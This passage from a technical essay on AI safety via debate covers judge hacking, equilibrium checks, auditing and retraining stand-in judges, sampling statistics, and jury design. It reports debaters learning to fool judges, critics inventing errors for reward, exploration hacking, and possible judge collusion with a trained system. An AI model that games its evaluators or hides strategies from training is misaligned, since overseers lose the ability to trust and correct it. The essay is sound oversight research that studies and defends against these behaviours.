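But a misled judge can lose this ability too, as the collapse without a word limit shows. Before that happens, the judge may start to favour the wrong features. If a critic finds it easier to cast doubt on an unusual correct proof than on a familiar wrong one, the proposer learns to write familiar solutions. A developer with some answer keys can check for this by comparing the judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions to the same question. The harm is limited if all the scores fall together, but if the gap between them shrinks or reverses,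 the scores have become a worse guide for training the proposer, even if the proposer's accuracy hasn't dropped yet.

Kenton and colleagues argue that debate's main benefit for alignment is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by mistake, because a model often rewarded for cheating may come to cheat more generally. This concern also applies to the critic. Both experiments used the same weights for both roles, so any reward the critic won by inventing errors also trained the model that would later answer users' questions. The habit might stay confined to the critic's role, which has its own prompt, but neither experiment tested this. Using separate weights for the critic would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

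Proposer accuracy can also hide faulty reasoning, because both experiments measured it by the final answer. This may be acceptable for a mathematics problem, but the reasoning is most of what a user needs from a research plan. There, a proposer that learned to satisfy a misled judge could be harmful without any loss of measured accuracy. The case for ignoring judge accuracy is therefore strongest on tasks where a developer could check the answers anyway.

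### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The 2018 argument for honesty applies only if training settles at an equilibrium, as Irving and colleagues hoped it would. A steady win rate in self-play cannot confirm that training has settled, because the win rate also stays steady when both players improve at the same speed.

To check whether the models kept improving, Kenton and colleagues paired proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Against the same critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against the same proposer, later critics did better until about 25%. After those points, neither showed consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. Proposer accuracy also levelled off around 40% of the way through training.

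This suggests that training had settled, but not that it had reached an equilibrium. The test paired players whose training differed by only 5% of the run, so it could have missed a slow cycle. More importantly, it used only strategies that training had already found, and either player might have a better one that training had not found.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain why training might stop short of an equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing only its own strategy. Training could get stuck at a point where small changes do not help but a larger one would. A model could also avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. To check for these problems, they suggest holding the proposer fixed and training the critic further to find new attacks.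 If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably had not missed any major weakness. With a frozen judge, people would need to check some of the new attacks, since these might work only because the judge is easy to fool.

The equilibrium in a proof can also require more precision than training provides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the proposer, called the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. An estimator gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim for further debate and is rewarded if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

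The design addresses arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, a prover might claim that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and asserting that no range contains an actual factor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be impossible in practice. In ordinary debate, the critic has to name the false claim, which it can't do. Here, the estimator only has to assign some doubt to every range, and the prover gains little because it doesn't know which range contains a factor either.

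Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, in a version they corrected in July 2026, that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. The result requires that the prover can almost always answer all its smaller claims, and that its conclusion does not depend too heavily on small changes in their probabilities. Both players must also come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoff, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is and d is the depth of the debate.

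For a guarantee of 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, each player must be within 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, of its best payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. A training curve that looks flat is not precise enough to show this. The proof also assumes that the human judgments at the end of the debate are correct, so replacing them with a fallible model adds another source of error.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game on questions about short stories. The main prover and estimator were copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Larger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote. The estimator learned to match these verdicts, while the prover trained with reinforcement learning for up to 100 rounds.

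Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not reliably lead to strategies that this kind of training can find. They attribute the failure to the structure of the problem rather than the size of the models.

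Their results do not support such a strong conclusion. The prover behaved almost the same after training as before, so the experiment could not show what successful training would have produced. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the verdicts used for training were noisy. They also trained the estimator directly for accurate probabilities, whereas in the theoretical game its reward is the opposite of the prover's. They propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then freezing it while the prover learns. This would help distinguish a flaw in the game from a failure to get training started.

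## Checking and correcting the judge during training

A frozen judge cannot learn from the debates that fool it. To keep a judge close to human verdicts while the debaters change, a developer needs people to go on judging some of the debates throughout training. The procedure could look like this:

1. Before training, measure how often people agree with the judge and with each other, and decide how large a drop will stop the run.
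2. Every few training steps, save a copy of the debaters and collect debates between the current versions.
3. Have people judge a sample of these debates without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Read the debates on which people and the judge disagree, and look for anything they have in common.
5. If agreement has dropped or a new kind of error has appeared, stop and retrain the judge on the new human verdicts. Test it on debates it has not seen, then resume from debaters saved before the error spread.

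None of the four experiments that trained language models to debate used the full procedure, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts. The first step can include debates selected by best-of-N. Arcadia Alignment found that picking the best of just ten responses sometimes exposed judge hacking, so a developer may discover some hacks before training starts.

### Warning signs

Some signs of trouble are visible only on questions with known answers. Others need human verdicts or just the training logs.

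| Sign | Needs ground truth? | Possible harmless cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accuracy falls | Yes | The latest questions are harder |
| The judge rejects more correct answers | Yes | The proposer explains its correct answers less fully |
| Agreement with people falls on fresh debates | No | The latest debates are closer |
| One role wins ever more often | No | That role is really getting better |
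| The judge's reasoning gets shorter and shallower | No | The solutions are easier to check |

The signs that need ground truth are the most reliable. A developer can mix questions with known answers into the training set without using the answers in the reward. Correct answers that the judge rejects are worth tracking separately, because they were the main symptom when the critic wore down the smaller judge in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. This method can miss tricks that work only on questions without an answer key, such as impressing the judge with a vague research plan.

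Neither a rising nor a steady win rate shows whether the proposer is fooling the judge. If the proposer goes from winning 60% of debates to winning 80%, its answers may have improved, or it may have learned to fool the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes the second outcome in models that train against their own verdicts with no reference answer to compare with.

The evidence for monitoring the judge's reasoning comes from one experiment. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, the judge's responses shrank to about a sixth of their original length as the proposer learned to hack the judge. Response length is easy to monitor, but it can't serve as a warning sign when the judge answers in one word.

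The most direct sign that the judge's imitation error is growing is a fall in its agreement with people, which the developer can measure on any question. It is also the only sign in the table that takes much human time to measure.

### How many debates to check

Suppose the judge starts to make a new kind of error on a share p of debates. If people check n debates at random, the chance that none of them contains the error is:

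(1 − p)^n

If the judge makes a particular error on 1% of debates, 100 checks miss it 37% of the time and 300 checks miss it 5% of the time. In general, if the error occurs in a fraction p of debates, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of missing it needs about 3/p checks, or about 3,000 for an error on one debate in 1,000.

These figures assume that the person who reads an affected debate notices the judge's error, but people may not. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that auditors find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. The developer can measure how often people notice errors by adding some debates with known judging errors. If people catch 80% of those, 300 checks have a 9% chance of missing a new error that affects 1% of debates, and it takes about 373 checks to bring that chance back down to 5%.

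Ordinary disagreement can also hide the error. Suppose one person and the judge normally disagree on 20% of debates, mostly close ones. They would disagree about 60 times in 300 checks, and the new error would add only two or three disagreements. Chance alone often moves the total by about seven, so the agreement rate would look normal.

The developer can narrow down the disagreements by asking four more people about each one. If people are evenly split on a close debate, all four will side with the first person only one time in 16, which leaves about four of the 60 close debates. If 90% of people would reject the judge's verdict in a debate with the new error, all four will reject it about two times in three. After collecting about 250 extra verdicts, the developer has about six debates to read closely, of which perhaps two contain the new error.

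### Which debates to check

Most of the checks should go to recent debates because training makes winning tactics more common. Suppose a trick appears in 0.1% of debates at first and doubles its share every five training steps. A developer who makes 500 checks at the start will miss it 61% of the time. If the developer instead makes 100 checks at the start and 100 more after each of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, the chance of missing it falls to 4%.

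Old debates can also be the wrong kind of evidence, since trained debaters may lead the judge to questions that people rarely ask. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that a developer can always get these questions by running the trained debaters.

Checking high-scoring debates helps for a similar reason. A trick is useful to the proposer only if the judge gives it a high score, so successful tricks are concentrated in high-scoring debates. Suppose the 1% of debates with the new error all fall in the tenth that the judge scores highest for the proposer. One in ten of those debates then contains the error, so 30 random checks among them have a 4% chance of missing it, about the same as 300 random checks across the whole set.

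Debates in which the critic tricked the judge are concentrated among the proposer's lowest scores, so the developer should sample the lowest scores as well as the highest. When training compares several debates on the same question, as in Wells and colleagues' work, the best ones to check are those that scored far above or below the others. These affect the debaters most, even if their scores are not extreme in the whole set.

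An uneven sample gives a misleading average unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose people disagree with the judge on 20% of the debates they check in the top tenth and 10% of those they check elsewhere. If they check equal numbers from each group, the raw disagreement rate is 15%. Weighting each group by its share of all debates gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10%, or 11%. Some checks should still be completely random, because the judge may make errors where the developer did not think to look.

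One hundred checks every five steps would total 2,000 over a 100-step run like that of Wells and colleagues. At ten minutes each, they would take about 330 hours, compared with 8,500 hours for people to judge every debate. A large developer could afford this, but the human work would still take far longer than the computation. Training would have to either wait for the verdicts or continue, possibly for many steps, with a judge that the debaters have already learned to fool.

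People auditing the judge should give their verdicts before they see the judge's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers answer difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer and could then research the question online. After researching, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An auditor who sees the judge's verdict first might similarly find reasons to agree with it, and the audit would then overstate how often people agree with the judge.

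### Retraining on new human verdicts

The new verdicts become training labels, like the first ones. But an audit may find only three debates with a new error, which is very little to learn from.

Once people recognise the pattern, the developer can search for more examples and label those too. The new examples should include sound arguments in the same style. If they included only arguments with meaningless equations, for instance, the judge might learn to reject every argument that contains equations, and a critic could exploit that instead.

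The old labels should stay in the training set. A judge trained only on the latest debates may lose its ability to handle earlier tricks, and the debaters could go back to them. The judge also overrates the proposer more often in the debates where the proposer scores highest, so oversampling those debates without correcting for it could make the judge underrate proposers in general. Researchers can check the judge's calibration afterwards on the randomly chosen debates.

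A developer with a prompted judge can add a warning to the prompt instead of retraining it. The warning needs testing, since long critiques swayed Kenton and colleagues' judge despite its instructions. If the training questions change subject, the developer should repeat the test that Elasky and colleagues recommend, to see whether the critic still classifies answers better than the judge.

Some evidence suggests that updating a judge during training works. Anthropic's judge became nearly five points more accurate at evaluating arguments about stories while the debaters trained against it. In the image games, consultancy lost accuracy with a frozen judge, and retraining the judge on carefully chosen evidence restored most of it.

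However, both judges learned from correct answers, and the players in the image experiment could not write arguments. Neither result shows that a few thousand human verdicts, some of them wrong, can correct a judge as fast as debaters find new weaknesses in it. Retraining the judge also changes which arguments win. The debaters may settle into arguing honestly, or they may move from one trick to another for as long as training continues. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by measuring whether each new error takes longer to appear than the last.

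### Why a jury needs different judges

Using several judges is another way to make judging harder to exploit. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed juries of human judges as a partial remedy for judge hacking. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us* that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. A jury helps if its members make fairly unrelated errors, but it can amplify an error they share.

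Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three researchers argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they urgently call for solutions. They also stress that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters can reach, not just perform well on average ones.

The argument builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

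p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.8, the total is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. For p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is worse than a single judge. More judges strengthen both effects:

| Independent judges | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
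| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) includes a proof that, when each judge is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy keeps rising with the number of judges and approaches 100%. *More, better or different* (2024) points out that the original theorem requires the judges to be independent and to all have the same fixed chance of being right. If three judges who are each right 80% of the time always make the same errors, their majority is also right 80% of the time, and adding more judges who make those same errors would not improve it.

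Debate makes it less likely that each juror is right more than half the time and that jurors' errors are independent. A judge that is right on 80% of ordinary debates may be right on only 40% of the debates that trained debaters produce. If the other jurors have the same weakness, adding them makes the majority verdict less accurate on those debates.

A jury of judges with different weaknesses is harder to fool than a single judge. Suppose equations fool one judge, claims of authority fool another and invented quotations fool a third. A debater with a wrong answer needs one trick to win over any one of these judges, but two to win a majority of the three.

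The benefit of using several judges depends on how the developer combines their scores into a reward. If a debater's trick fools one of three judges into giving the wrong answer 0.95 while the other two give it 0.1, the average is 0.38 but the median is 0.1. Averaging therefore rewards the debater for its first trick, and it can add a second later, while the median gives it no extra reward until it can fool two judges at once.

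Copies of one model make a poor jury because they share the same weaknesses. Eight copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth only about 1.1 independent judges, according to the earlier formula for correlated votes. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating more responses cannot remove a judge's systematic biases.

Different models may still make the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five models reached 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent. Panels whose models debated each other before the verdict never beat their strongest member. Carro and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they enlarged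 their panels of Claude copies from three judges to seven.

A small amount of human data can correct judges' biases better than adding more model judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, researchers at the National University of Singapore used about 200 hours of human annotation to estimate and correct the biases of models judging feedback from 14 other models on 366 faulty Python programs. This cut the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best combination of model judges. However, the models giving feedback were not being trained to fool the judges. A correction that raises or lowers all of a debater's scores equally would also leave the debater's incentives unchanged.

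### What people still have to do

Retraining and juries can bring a judge's judgments closer to people's, but they do not remove the errors that people share. Recchia and colleagues found signs of one such error when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Conversations that led to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 in the others. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

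This strategy can make a person and a chatbot more accurate together than either is alone, without the person checking anything. A preliminary experiment with 192 people used questions that most participants could not answer unaided. People who discussed the questions with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Showing people an argument for each answer raised their accuracy to 73%, which was no better than accepting the model's answer.

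A stand-in judge that imitated such people would learn to defer to a capable proposer. Its agreement with people would stay high, as would its accuracy while the proposer was usually right, but it would offer little protection when the proposer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debates, where a critic might make such deference harder.

Buhl and colleagues treat human error as a separate assumption in their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A simulated human judge decides its debates, and the argument requires two claims about that judge:

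- Human judgment has only a limited systematic error compared with reality.
- The simulated judge has only a limited systematic error compared with human judgment.

These are limits on the human error (H − T) and the imitation error (J − H). Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so the case depends on the systematic ones. To support the limit on human error, they suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. In subjects without such questions, researchers could at least look for known biases. Nobody yet knows how small the error has to be, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

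For the second claim, they mainly worry that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They propose showing that the judge is incapable of such a scheme, which is plausible because the judge doesn't need superhuman abilities. But the judges in the 2026 experiments made mistakes without any apparent scheme, because the debaters found their weaknesses. Since a judge could pass every test for deception and still be easy to fool, the second claim also needs the kind of audit described above, on debates from the current debaters.

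The audit would have to continue after release, because Buhl and colleagues plan to keep training the research system while it is in use, with the same reward as before. This gives the system more time to find any weakness in the judge that it has not yet found.

People would have less work to do if they could judge each debate by reading less of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much a judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict.

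In their main method, one debater writes down every step of a long computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step to check, since 2^20 is about a million. It then reads one bit for the result of that step and two for its inputs. For a computation with s steps, the total is at most:

log₂ s + 3

Every problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question. This is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question, and some problems may need several times as many. For example, the formula would allow 63 bits if checking the debate took 10^18 steps.

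The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge works. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the one step it checks, where a single error could reverse the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is a language model whose workings they cannot inspect. They also ask how many questions about human values a debate would need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a model suited to that question, representing human judgment as a source that the debaters and the judge can consult, and aims to design debates that consult it as rarely as possible.

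Both papers count the human input needed to decide a debate, not the number of human verdicts needed to train or audit a stand-in judge. But if a person could decide each debate in 30 seconds instead of ten minutes, judging all 51,000 debates in a training run would take about 430 hours, only about 100 more than auditing 2,000 full debates. People could then judge every debate themselves, but only if language models can learn to reduce an argument in ordinary prose to one step that a person can reliably check.
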